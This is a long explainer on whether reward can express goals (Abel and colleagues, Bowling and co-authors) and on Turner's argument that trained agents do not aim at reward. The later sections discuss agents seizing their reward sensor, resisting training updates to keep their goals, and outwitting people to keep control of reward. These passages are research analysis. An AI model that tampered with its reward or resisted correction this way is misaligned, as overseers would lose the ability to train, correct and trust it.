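Say γ is 0.9, the brush earns 3 in the office and 2 in the kitchen, and the vacuum cleaner earns 1 in the office and 5 in the kitchen. The four policies then have these returns:

| Office | Kitchen | Acceptable | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brush | Vacuum | Yes | 39.5 |
| Vacuum | Brush | Yes | 14.7 |
| Brush | Brush | No | 25.3 |
| Vacuum | Vacuum | No | 28.9 |

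One acceptable policy has the highest return of the four, but the other has the lowest. The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to 54.2, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The two sums are equal for any choice of rewards, because each pair of policies uses each tool once in each room. If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair's sum would be larger, so no choice of rewards can work.

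Abel and colleagues also prove that changing the discount, or the way the actions lead from state to state, would not help. The reason is a standard fact about these environments. From any policy that isn't optimal, one can reach an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the return. If a reward puts all the acceptable policies above all the others, this path can never leave the acceptable set. But the two acceptable policies here differ in both rooms, so any such path between them passes through a policy that uses one tool everywhere. (If both are optimal already, then each tool is a best choice in each room, and every combination is optimal too.)

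The same reasoning applies to a more natural task, "always move in the same direction", for an agent on a grid that observes only its position. Always going left and always going up are both acceptable policies, but converting one into the other by changing the action at one square at a time produces intermediate policies that turn corners and so fail the task.

A small change to the task can make a reward possible, at least in the looser sense. Suppose the designer would accept any policy except using the vacuum cleaner in both rooms. No reward can make the three acceptable policies tie for the best return, because the fourth would then tie with them. But if they only need a higher return than the fourth, she can give 1 for using the brush and 0 for using the vacuum cleaner. A robot that maximises this reward will use the brush in both rooms, which is one of the policies she accepts.

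She could also keep the original task and give the robot a memory. If the state includes the last tool it used, she can reward it for switching. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Abel and colleagues showed in later work that constructing a new state in this way solves the problem. Remembering one tool is enough in this example, but a reward that could depend on the entire history would have to cover 2³⁰ cases, more than a billion, after thirty choices of tool. Abel and colleagues doubt that an agent could reasonably learn from such rewards in general.

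*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) overstates the theorem by informally restating it as though every finite environment contained a task of this kind. In an environment with one state and two actions, for example, the designer can express any list of acceptable actions by giving a reward of 1 for each action on the list and 0 for the rest.

### Finding a reward when one exists

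Abel and colleagues also give a method that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It starts from how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. In the two rooms with γ at 0.9, the policy that brushes the office and vacuums the kitchen has discounted counts of 5.26 and 4.74, so its return is 5.26 times the reward for brushing the office plus 4.74 times the reward for vacuuming the kitchen. Only the rewards are unknown, so each requirement that one policy have a higher return than another is a linear inequality. Standard linear programming software can solve a set of these efficiently.

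For a list of acceptable policies, the method only has to compare them with the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, which Abel and colleagues call the fringe. By the argument about paths, a reward that ranks the acceptable policies above the fringe also ranks them above all other unacceptable policies. The method requires that rewards can take any value. If the designer may only use a fixed, finite set of numbers, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm for it is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

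To see how common the failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random lists of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the lists couldn't be expressed as a reward. More lists could be expressed when the acceptable policies didn't have to tie, and fewer when the policies on a list were very different from one another. These results show that the failures aren't confined to one contrived example, but not how often real designers will meet them, because a person would usually have some idea behind their list instead of choosing policies at random.

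In another experiment, an agent crosses a four-by-three grid to reach a flag, and one square is on fire. It slips sideways on 35% of its moves. The usual reward is +1 at the flag and −1 in the fire. Abel and colleagues listed two policies they wanted for their caution. Under both, an agent beside the fire always chooses a safe direction and waits for a slip to carry it onward. With a reward that their method computed from these two policies, a Q-learning agent soon learned one of them. With the usual reward, its policy ended up slightly different on average over 50 runs. Although the usual reward seems an obvious way to encourage caution, it encourages slightly less than they wanted.

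Abel and colleagues' method needs a full description of the environment, and its answer may not hold in another. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know which building her robot will clean may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward, even if she could write one for each building.

### Goals as preferences over histories

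A list of acceptable policies already specifies what the agent should do in every state, leaving it very little to work out. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* objects that this fits badly with McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computation needed to achieve a goal. Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney therefore define goals without mentioning policies or the environment.

They define a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is a record of observations and actions from the start up to some moment. Because events are uncertain, the preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of either of two histories. The designer can hold the same goal in any building, and the building only affects which histories can happen. One policy is better than another if, from some moment onwards, the designer always prefers the gamble over histories that the first policy has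 produced so far to the one the second has produced.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four conditions, or axioms, for preferences over gambles. Completeness requires that, given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she prefers a clean kitchen to clean desks and clean desks to a full bin, she also prefers the clean kitchen to the full bin.

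Independence requires her to ignore whatever two gambles have in common. If she prefers a clean kitchen to clean desks, she must also prefer a 30% chance of a clean kitchen to a 30% chance of clean desks, as long as the other 70% brings the same result in both gambles. Now suppose she likes a clean kitchen best, clean desks less, and a flood least. Continuity requires that there be some probability at which a gamble between the clean kitchen and the flood is exactly as good to her as the clean desks.

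Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when one can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that a gamble with a higher average utility is always preferable. Applied to histories, this already gives a version of the reward hypothesis. If h is the history so far and t is the next step, let the reward be the amount by which that step raises the utility:

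r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t means h followed by t. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history (counting the empty history as 0), so maximising their expected sum is the same as following the preferences. The hypothesis therefore follows from the four axioms if the reward can depend on the whole history. The drawback is that computing such a reward requires remembering the whole history. A Markov reward avoids this but needs a fifth axiom.

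### The fifth axiom

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* calls the extra condition temporal γ-indifference. It attaches to each possible step t a number γ(t) between 0 and 1. If A and B are gambles over histories, and t·A is the gamble A with the step t placed in front, then the designer must be indifferent between these two mixtures:

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ∼ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

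The fractions are probabilities, and ∼ means indifference. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

So a step in front of two possible futures may shrink the difference between them, but may not affect it in any other way.

The condition is easiest to follow when γ(t) is 1, because both probabilities are then one half. Suppose a coin flip determines whether the robot clears the kitchen or a single desk, and t is a minute of recharging. On one plan the robot recharges first only if the job is the kitchen, and on the other only if the job is the desk. Both plans have the same chance of a recharge, and the axiom requires the designer to be indifferent between them, even if the kitchen matters far more to her than the desk. If she cares which job is delayed, her γ(t) has to be lower.

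With γ(t) at 0.5, the probabilities are two thirds and one third. Suppose clearing the kitchen is worth 10, clearing the desk is worth 4, and the minute of recharging is worth −1. Recharging first and then clearing the kitchen is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, and recharging first and then clearing the desk is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. The first mixture is worth ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 4 = 4 and the second is worth ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 10 = 4, so she is indifferent between them, as the axiom requires.

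Bowling and his co-authors prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r, together with the discount γ, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where the empty history has utility 0. Applying this repeatedly to a history of three steps gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), which is the ordinary discounted return when γ is the same for every step. A step with γ at 0 ends the task, because nothing after it counts.

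In practice a designer usually picks the discount, often for convenience. In this theorem her preferences determine both the discount and the reward, except that she can multiply every reward by the same positive number. If she picks a discount that doesn't match her preferences, there may be no Markov reward that expresses them.

The task with the two tools fails the fifth axiom. If the agent brushes the office, the designer prefers that it vacuum the kitchen, and if it vacuums the office, she prefers that it brush the kitchen. The first step reverses her preference about the second, but γ(t) can't be negative, so a step can only shrink or erase a preference.

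This theorem built on earlier work. Silviu Pitis had applied the theory of rational choice to discounting in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and concluded that no fixed discount can capture every preference that seems rational, so the discount should depend on the state and action. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, added an axiom of memorylessness to the usual four. Memorylessness requires that the past never changes how someone compares possible futures. They proved that such preferences correspond to a reward for each step and a positive multiplier on everything after that step. A stronger axiom, additivity, sets all the multipliers to 1, which leaves a plain sum of rewards. Memorylessness amounts to the fifth axiom with discounts above 1 allowed, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows, and additivity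 amounts to the fifth axiom with every discount equal to 1.

### Goals that break an axiom

Many goals that engineers use fail at least one of these conditions. Goals that include a limit are a common example. Suppose the designer wants as many cans as possible, provided that the robot causes no more than two complaints a day on average. Plan A collects 40 cans and causes one complaint. Plan B collects 100 cans but causes three complaints, which is over the limit, so she prefers A. Plan C collects 20 cans and causes no complaints. If the robot tosses a coin between A and C, it averages 30 cans and half a complaint. If it tosses a coin between B and C, it averages 60 cans and one and a half complaints, which is within the limit, so she prefers the mixture with B. Mixing both plans with C reverses her preference, which violates independence.

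A limit can also break continuity. Suppose the best permitted plan collects 100 cans and causes exactly two complaints, a dull plan collects 50 cans and causes none, and a reckless plan causes three. The best plan is better than the dull one, but mixing in any chance of the reckless plan, however small, goes over the limit and makes the mixture worse than the dull plan. Continuity requires some mixture of the best and reckless plans to be exactly as good as the dull one, and here none is.

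Penalizing risk causes a different difficulty. In an example adapted from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a robot gets 0 or 1 cans in the morning with equal probability, and in the afternoon it can choose to collect 0 or 1 more. The designer scores a policy by its average total minus four times the variance, a measure of how much the total varies. Always collecting in the afternoon gives totals of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.5. Collecting only after an empty morning always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1. The best afternoon action depends on the morning's result, which a policy based only on the current state can't use. Bowling and his co-authors trace this to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the morning's result to the state.

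The extra state repairs the policy, but this way of scoring also breaks independence. A guaranteed can scores 1 and no can scores 0, so the designer prefers the can. But an even chance of a can scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, so she prefers no can to an even chance of one. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* likewise says that independence excludes risk-sensitive goals. It cites the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people break the axiom because they value certainty.

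A more sensible way for a designer to be cautious is to value each extra can less than the one before. This satisfies the four older axioms but usually breaks the fifth, because a can's value then depends on how many the robot already has. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount is a single fixed number, no Markov reward can express this kind of caution about the return.

A discount that varies from step to step does allow some caution. Suppose n cans are worth 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so one is worth 0.5, two 0.75 and three 0.875. The designer can express this by setting a reward of 0.5 for each can and halving the weight of all later rewards each time the robot collects one. A guaranteed can is then worth 0.5, and an even chance of two cans or none is worth 0.375, so the robot takes the guaranteed can. Whether caution counts as an exception to the reward hypothesis therefore depends partly on what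 sort of discount the hypothesis allows.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, with several objectives, a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. This excludes ranking policies by their lowest score on any objective, the rule that put sweeping with a brush above both vacuuming all day and staying in the cupboard. If the rule uses average scores, it violates independence. The designer is indifferent between vacuuming and the cupboard, since each scores 0 on one objective, but she prefers a coin toss between them to either one.

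Using several rewards helps with the two rooms. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies has a list of Markov rewards that characterises it. In the two rooms, for instance, one reward could count uses of the brush and another uses of the vacuum cleaner, and the designer could accept only policies that earn something on both.

Goals with strict priorities violate continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study a condition they call Safety First, under which a gamble with any chance of a particular terrible outcome, however small, is worse than any gamble without it. They build on a 1954 result by the mathematician Melvin Hausner, who showed that without continuity, people with otherwise rational preferences still maximise an expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers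 compared lexicographically, so a later number matters only when all the earlier ones are tied. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to decisions over time, with a list of rewards at each step and a matrix in place of the discount. In their setting, the best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, unlike the best policies for goals with limits on averages.

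A designer should think hard before giving up continuity, though. If every trip across the office has a one in a billion chance of injuring someone, and staying in the cupboard has none, a robot that puts safety first will never leave the cupboard. Most people who say safety comes first would let it out, which suggests they do have a break-even point, however extreme.

Even some standard training methods break the independence axiom. Many add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are, partly to keep the agent exploring. Suppose two actions are each worth 1. By independence, choosing between them at random should also be worth 1, but with a common form of the bonus it is worth 1 + log 2, or about 1.69. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proposes applying independence only to events outside the agent's control. An agent that chooses for itself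 can still change its mind, so having the choice may be worth something extra. With further axioms about choice, this leads to exactly the usual bonus. Pitis acknowledges that the result depends heavily on one of these axioms, and that it is a strong assumption. It links how often the agent picks an action to how much the agent would lose if that action were unavailable.

Other goals fall outside the framework because a history contains only what happened. Skalse and Abate discuss instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start", which concern what the agent could have done. Two robots in different buildings might have identical histories even though one had passed through a door that locked behind it. Abel and colleagues give a similar example, in which the designer cares what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Two agents that differ only in what they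 would do there produce the same histories, so by the definition in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* the designer can't prefer one to the other. That seems reasonable when the state is a room the robot will never enter, but less so when the question is whether the robot would obey an order to stop that it never receives.

Each of these cases can count against the reward hypothesis or against the goal. Bowling and his co-authors don't decide between the two, and offer their theorem as a statement of what the hypothesis requires. They answer the objection that people often choose irrationally by saying that how people behave is separate from the goals they are trying to achieve, and that their result assumes goals which can be stated rationally. A designer who prefers no can to an even chance of a free one has probably made a mistake, and rewards are hardly at fault for being unable to express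 that preference. A limit on the average number of complaints is harder to dismiss as a mistake, since managers and regulators routinely set such limits.

### The agent's goals and the designer's

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* calls a goal subjective if the preferences in the theorem are the agent's preferences about its own observations and actions. It calls a goal objective if they are the designer's preferences about what she observes. The theorem applies to both, because it holds for histories made of any kind of step.

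With an objective goal, the designer applies the discount before sending rewards to the agent. A reward that depends only on her latest observation is Markov for her, even if the agent sees less and could not work out the reward itself. Her observations can also include running totals, such as the number of cans so far.

The theorem about subjective goals assumes an agent with consistent preferences over every possible gamble. Nobody derived those preferences from a neural network, so the theorem doesn't show what trained agents want. A trained bin robot that is only a bundle of habits may have no such preferences, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it. If its preferences do satisfy the axioms, some reward represents them, but this needn't be the reward the designer used in training. The theorem applies equally to a robot that cares about rubbish being in the bin and one that cares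 about the sensor.

The theorem about objective goals concerns whether the reward ranks policies as the designer would. It doesn't show that training will find a policy near the top of that ranking, or what such a policy would aim at. Abel and colleagues don't address this either. They define Bob as maximising reward and leave the question of how reward affects his learning to future work.

### Values that can't be compared

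Most of the doubts about the hypothesis in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* concern completeness, which looks like the most harmless of the axioms. The paper draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that things are comparable only in some respect. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't simply be greater. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and it is unclear what scale could measure the value of both a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

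Being unable to compare two outcomes is different from being indifferent between them. A designer who is indifferent between a cleaner office and more privacy for the staff would prefer whichever one was improved even slightly. If she can't compare them, she still won't have a preference after the office is made very slightly cleaner. The economist Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility without completeness in 1962, partly because completeness is such a strong assumption about people's preferences.

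When Alice leaves some pairs of policies unranked, a reward can still agree with every comparison she does make. But the reward gives every policy a return, so it also ranks the pairs she left open. This may not matter much for a robot that has to act at nine o'clock, since it will choose cleanliness or privacy anyway. It matters more if people later read the reward as a statement of her values, or if she would have wanted the robot to ask her.

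*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* recommends staying open to other ways of stating goals. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 and shows which can express more than others. A 2025 reply, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accepts the theorem with its five axioms but questions how widely it applies. It says that in the usual picture of evolution, an ultimate goal operates across generations, while an organism pursues other goals within its lifetime, such as finding food or keeping its temperature steady. It argues that the reward hypothesis meets separate difficulties at each level.

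Abel and Ho compare a reward function to a sentence whose meaning is the preferences over policies that it expresses. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, and doubling every reward leaves the designer's preferences unchanged. Two quite different reward functions can also have the same best policies.

They illustrate this with reward shaping, in which a designer adds smaller rewards along the way. Suppose she gives the bin robot an extra 0.1 for each step towards the bin. The robot can then keep collecting reward by stepping back and forth, so she also has to subtract reward for each step away. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the general form for such additions. The designer assigns a number to each state, and the extra reward for a step is the discounted number of the new state minus the number of the old one. Additions of this form leave the best policies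 unchanged, so infinitely many rewards set the robot the same task.

Someone watching a perfectly trained robot therefore could not tell which of these rewards the designer had used. They also could not tell from its behaviour how the robot represents the task, or whether it does so at all. The robot might hold something like a reward, a description of a clean office, or a short program for checking the floor. Abel and Ho treat how an agent represents its goal as a separate question from which preferences that goal expresses, and they suggest studying goal representation in people and animals too.

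## The 2022 argument that trained agents do not aim at reward

Alex Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target* on 25 July 2022, fourteen months after "Reward is enough". The essay argues that trained agents do not, in general, try to maximise reward. Turner, who had done his PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning, says that he too used to believe they did.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets plenty of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. In his example, a reward optimiser would choose the reward signal that normally comes from eating pizza over eating the pizza and getting no signal. The lever and the second bin give the office robot the same kind of choice. The definition covers only choices, so an agent can be a reward optimiser even if nothing inside it represents reward.

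His first claim is that deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks on reward, won't produce agents that value the reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". He expects intelligent agents to care about reward a little, as some people do, but to care more about other things. His second claim is that reward is a tool for changing a network, which he says "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", rather than a statement of how good an outcome is. He later gave the example of a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs and starts by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. She gives the treat because of what the dog will learn from it, not because she thinks lifted paws are good in themselves.

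People may not fit the first claim. In a footnote, Turner says that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. If pleasure were the brain's reward signal, those people would be reward optimisers by his definition, at least about pizza. He doubts that pleasure and the reward signal are the same, but says he doesn't know how they are related.

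### Whom Turner was arguing against

Turner mainly criticises textbooks and surveys. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and a well-known survey says that the agent's job is to find a policy that maximises reinforcement in the long run. One commenter defended these sentences by saying that the field divides the work between a designer, who writes a reward to encourage good behaviour, and the "agent", meaning the learning algorithm, which maximises it. This is a fair reading of the textbooks, which mostly describe a problem and ways to solve it. But "agent" also refers to the trained network, so a reader can easily conclude that the network aims to maximise reward.

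Turner later said that *AGI Ruin* contained a similar mistake. In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote this list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Turner wrote in January 2023 that Yudkowsky didn't seem to understand deeply that reward is not the optimisation target.

The text only partly supports this. In item 16 on the MIRI list, Yudkowsky says that training hard on an exact loss function (a score that training tries to minimise) doesn't create an AI that keeps pursuing that function in new environments. This is very close to Turner's first claim, and Yudkowsky published it a month earlier. In item 18, he warns that an AI could get a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who issue it, but he uses "even if" to introduce the case of an AI that wants reward.

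Turner has a better case against item 19, where Yudkowsky writes that current methods, if they work at all, can in theory align an AI only with functions of its sense data and rewards. Turner replies that nobody knows how to make an agent care about those either. Yudkowsky could agree, given item 16. They disagree more over Turner's second claim. Yudkowsky treats a reward as a possible goal and asks what would happen if a powerful AI maximised it. Turner thinks designers should stop looking for rewards that are safe to maximise, because they won't get a maximiser, and should ask instead what an agent will learn from each reward.

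### A policy-gradient update with two actions

The essay's central argument is about what a reward does inside a training algorithm. Suppose the office robot is holding a can and can drop it in the bin or on the floor. Its network gives the bin a score x and the floor a score y, and the robot chooses the bin with probability

p = eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ)

Write π(a) for the probability of action a and R(a) for its reward. The expected reward J is the sum of π(a)R(a) over the two actions. To raise J, the algorithm needs its gradient ∇J, which says how J changes with each score. The gradient of π(a) equals π(a) times the gradient of its logarithm, so

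∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a)

This is an average over the actions the robot itself takes. The algorithm can therefore estimate it from a single action and adjust the scores, written together as θ, by

θ ← θ + α R(a) ∇log π(a)

where α is the step size. Ronald Williams published this method, called REINFORCE, in 1992. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common way of training language models on reward, is a refinement of it.

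If the robot chooses the bin, ∇log π(a) is 1 − p for x and −(1 − p) for y. If both scores start at 0, p is 0.5. Suppose the robot drops the can in the bin, the sensor gives a reward of 1, and the step size is 1. Then x rises to 0.5, y falls to −0.5, and p becomes e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or about 0.73. A second rewarded drop would raise p to 0.82. If the first reward had been 2, p would have risen to 0.88, and if it had been 0, p would have stayed at 0.5.

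The reward only multiplies the size of the step and isn't an input to the network. When the robot picks up its next can, it chooses using the two scores. If the designer unplugs the sensor and stops the training, the robot will still choose the bin 73% of the time. So it isn't true by definition that an agent trained on reward wants reward.

In the first version of the essay, Turner wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general. Many of them subtract the predicted reward from the actual reward. If the robot gets a reward of 1 when the prediction was 2, the update uses −1, and p falls from 0.5 to 0.27 even though the reward was positive.

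### Why the updates don't separate rubbish from reward

The two scores don't represent anything, so they can't show what the robot aims at. Suppose instead that the network computes two signals for each action. The signal b is 1 if the action will put rubbish in the bin, and the signal s is 1 if the action will set off the sensor. Otherwise, each is 0. The score of an action is ub + vs, where training adjusts the weights u and v. A robot with a large u steers towards rubbish in the bin, and a robot with a large v steers towards reward.

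In training, both signals are always 1 for the bin and 0 for the floor. Suppose both weights start at 0, and the robot drops a can in the bin and earns 1. The gradient for each weight is its signal's value for the chosen action minus the signal's average over both actions. Both gradients are therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so u and v rise to 0.5, and the probability of choosing the bin is again 0.73. Every later update in training also changes u and v equally.

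The designer then offers the robot a choice between the lever and the bin without a sensor. The lever scores v and the bin scores u. Both are 0.5, so the robot is equally likely to choose either. If u had started at 1 and v at 0, no amount of training would have changed the gap between them, and the robot would choose the bin 73% of the time. Swapping the starting weights would make it choose the lever 73% of the time instead.

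Real networks don't start with two neat signals, and a signal's strength matters as well as its weight. If s were half as strong as b, its weight would grow half as fast and each unit of weight would have half the effect, so reward would gain a quarter as much influence. Turner's case depends on such differences in strength. A robot that picks up cans has to represent cans and bins in some way, but it can do the job without representing a number in the training software. He also suggests that training modifies a network's existing concepts more easily than it creates new ones. Like Turner, I expect b to be strong and s to be weak in a robot that starts with random parameters. The argument is weaker for a network that has already learned a lot about how people train AI, and Turner says in the essay that he hasn't analysed language models trained with reinforcement learning after learning from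 text.

Turner compares the idea that an early agent thinks about reward to the idea that an agent in a blue room thinks about blue walls. Reward and blue walls were both present when the robot succeeded, and he asks why anyone would consider either idea. But the wall is blue whether the can lands in the bin or on the floor, so a signal for blue walls would be 1 for both actions. Its value minus its average would always be 0, and its weight would never change. A signal for reward differs between the actions, and training strengthens it as much as an equally strong signal for rubbish. The comparison is fair only as a reminder that a signal has to exist before training can strengthen it.

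Sensor errors can also break the tie. Suppose the robot, with both weights at 0.5, picks up a pen. Dropping it in the bin has b = 0 and s = 1, so the robot does this with probability 0.62. If it does, it earns 1, v rises to 0.88, and u stays the same. The robot then chooses the lever over the bin without a sensor 59% of the time. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this objection in the comments. He argued that reward will differ from success at the task during training unless the designer takes extraordinary care, and that a policy that tracks reward scores higher when they differ.

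One pen doesn't settle the question, because a signal for "anything in the bin" would fit it just as well. In Turner's terms, selecting for reward equally selects for whatever always accompanies it. But if an agent trains on hundreds of different tasks, each with its own errors, fewer things accompany reward every time. Turner partly concedes this, writing that a broad set of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might all strengthen thoughts about reward, while each task strengthens its own skills only in its own setting. He adds that such training favours doing the rewarded activities just as strongly.

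The update rule therefore does not by itself determine what the agent aims at. Predicting the aim requires knowing what the network represents at the start and how often reward fails to match success at the task during training.

### Does the agent ever try the lever?

Turner has further reasons to expect that agents won't end up aiming at reward. One concerns theorems that guarantee certain algorithms find the best policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of values for every situation and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1,000 that is forty steps away is worth about 15 now, so an agent following the finished table passes up a nearby can worth 1 to pursue it. Turner remarks that if people learned this way, they would have to cross the world to take a drug that was rewarding enough.

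Value iteration works from a complete description of the world. Methods that learn from experience generally need to try every action in every situation repeatedly to get the same guarantee. A robot that did this in a real building would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to real agents, which won't explore ways of seizing their reward.

In the two-action example, suppose the lever gives a reward of 100, the bin gives 1, and the robot pulls the lever with probability q. Its expected reward is 1 + 99q, which rises with the lever's relative score at a rate of 99q(1 − q). This rate is about 25 when q is 0.5, about 0.0001 when q is one in a million, and 0 when q is 0. Training therefore doesn't push a robot that never pulls the lever towards pulling it, however large the reward would be.

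But q is rarely exactly 0. A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of pulling the lever on each try has a 63% chance of pulling it at least once in a million tries, and with a step size of 1, a single reward of 100 would make it pull the lever almost every time afterwards. Turner suggests keeping the button away from the AI until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do. This is sensible, but it makes the outcome depend on the designer's precautions. Exploration also matters less if reward already differs from success at the task during ordinary work, as with the pen, because the robot then learns about reward without going near a lever.

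### Evolution and human motives

Turner rejects the common inference that agents will aim at reward because training selects agents that get a lot of it. He argues, as Mikulik had in 2019, that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly the number of copies of an animal's genes that it and its relatives pass on) without producing animals that aim at fitness. Yudkowsky uses the same example in item 16.

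"Reward is enough" holds that evolution maximises a reward. If so, people are a case in which maximising a reward produced intelligence without producing agents that aim at that reward. The example can therefore support both the 2021 paper and Turner's essay.

Evolution gives Turner the one exception he needs to refute a universal rule, but it is much weaker evidence about how often training on reward will produce a reward optimiser. Animals had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a goal, whereas a future AI may know exactly how its reward works. Christiano also pointed out that people do have a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren, and that further selection would presumably strengthen it.

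Turner later argued that a person's lifetime is a better comparison than evolution, because the brain, like a neural network, learns through many small updates. People grow up with reward signals for things like food and company and come to care about their dogs and their friends. Christiano replied that brains seem to do much more than learn from reward, so reinforcement learning may have little to do with why people care about things other than reward.

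### Agents that protect their aims

Turner's last argument is that an agent with an aim other than reward has a reason not to become a reward optimiser. Suppose the robot wants rubbish in the bin and understands its own training. It can predict that pulling the lever would make it pull the lever more often and put less rubbish in the bin. So it leaves the lever alone, much as a person who cares about her children might refuse to try heroin.

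In the comments, Turner illustrated this with an agent that has learned to want raspberries, which earn a reward of 1. A blueberry that earns 100 lies at the end of a maze. The agent foresees that eating the blueberry would change what it wants, so it never enters the maze. A critic replied that an agent able to predict the effect of the training update could also predict the reward of 100, and that existing programs that plan with a learned model would seek out the blueberry. This is true of programs that choose by predicted reward, but Turner's agent chooses by how many raspberries it expects, so predicting a reward of 100 gives it a reason to avoid the blueberry.

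The argument therefore works only if the agent acquires a stable aim before it understands its training well enough to pursue reward. Turner expects this order because he thinks an agent will come to aim at something that accompanied reward in the past before it can aim at reward itself. He offers no experiment to support this.

Self-protection can also give an agent a reason to seek reward. If the designer updates the robot only after each day's work and keeps whichever behaviour scored best, a robot that wants to keep its goal of getting rubbish into the bin should try to score well. If it refuses to pull the lever, a robot that does pull it might replace it. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says in a footnote that an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent changes to its values that it didn't endorse. Pope counts this as seeking power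 rather than reward. Someone watching the robot take over the sensor might not be able to tell which of the two it was seeking.

### Agents that plan for reward

Christiano's broader objection was that a policy with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually score higher by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He took this as a strong initial reason to expect training to find such policies. When Turner asked how thoughts about reward would get started, Christiano answered that one could ask the same about GPT-3, which began training with no representation of what words mean. Turner replied that predicting text gives a network an exact correction towards the right word, while reinforcement learning gives it only a score for the action it took. This difference makes an aim at reward slower to learn but does not rule it out.

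In August 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued for the opposite conclusion in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can find out which by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

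They assume that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person, understands the value of testing them, and has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis. They also assume that the agent gives up little by running the test, has enough options to take control of its reward, and can outwit people who try to stop it. Under these assumptions, they expect it to seize control of what the camera sees and to use as many resources as it can to keep that control, with disastrous results for everyone else.

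Like the bin robot, the agent in Cohen's paper has a record that fits two possible goals. It runs an experiment to find out which one is its reward, because that is the one it wants. A robot that wants rubbish in the bin would have no use for the result. So the conclusion follows for an agent that treats past rewards as information about its goal and plans accordingly. The dispute with Turner is over whether training produces such agents. In a later note under *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio cited Cohen's paper in a talk, just after telling the audience that trained policies maximise reward by default.

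The writer Gwern Branwen objected that Turner's argument doesn't apply to agents that plan with a model, which he said matter most for the future. Turner has since added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, though he expects to reach similar conclusions about many agents that plan.

Their best test case was AlphaZero, which searches through future moves using a network's estimates of who will win. Turner argued that the program as a whole needn't be optimising its reward. In his view, most of its strength comes from what the network has learned, and the network may have learned to value something that accompanied reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. The key question for him is probably how much of the computation is search. Gwern answered that the network is only a shortcut, because with enough search the program reaches the ends of games and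 uses the true result, so errors in the network's estimates stop mattering. He pointed out that Go programs which are ahead will give up territory to make victory safer, because their reward depends only on winning.

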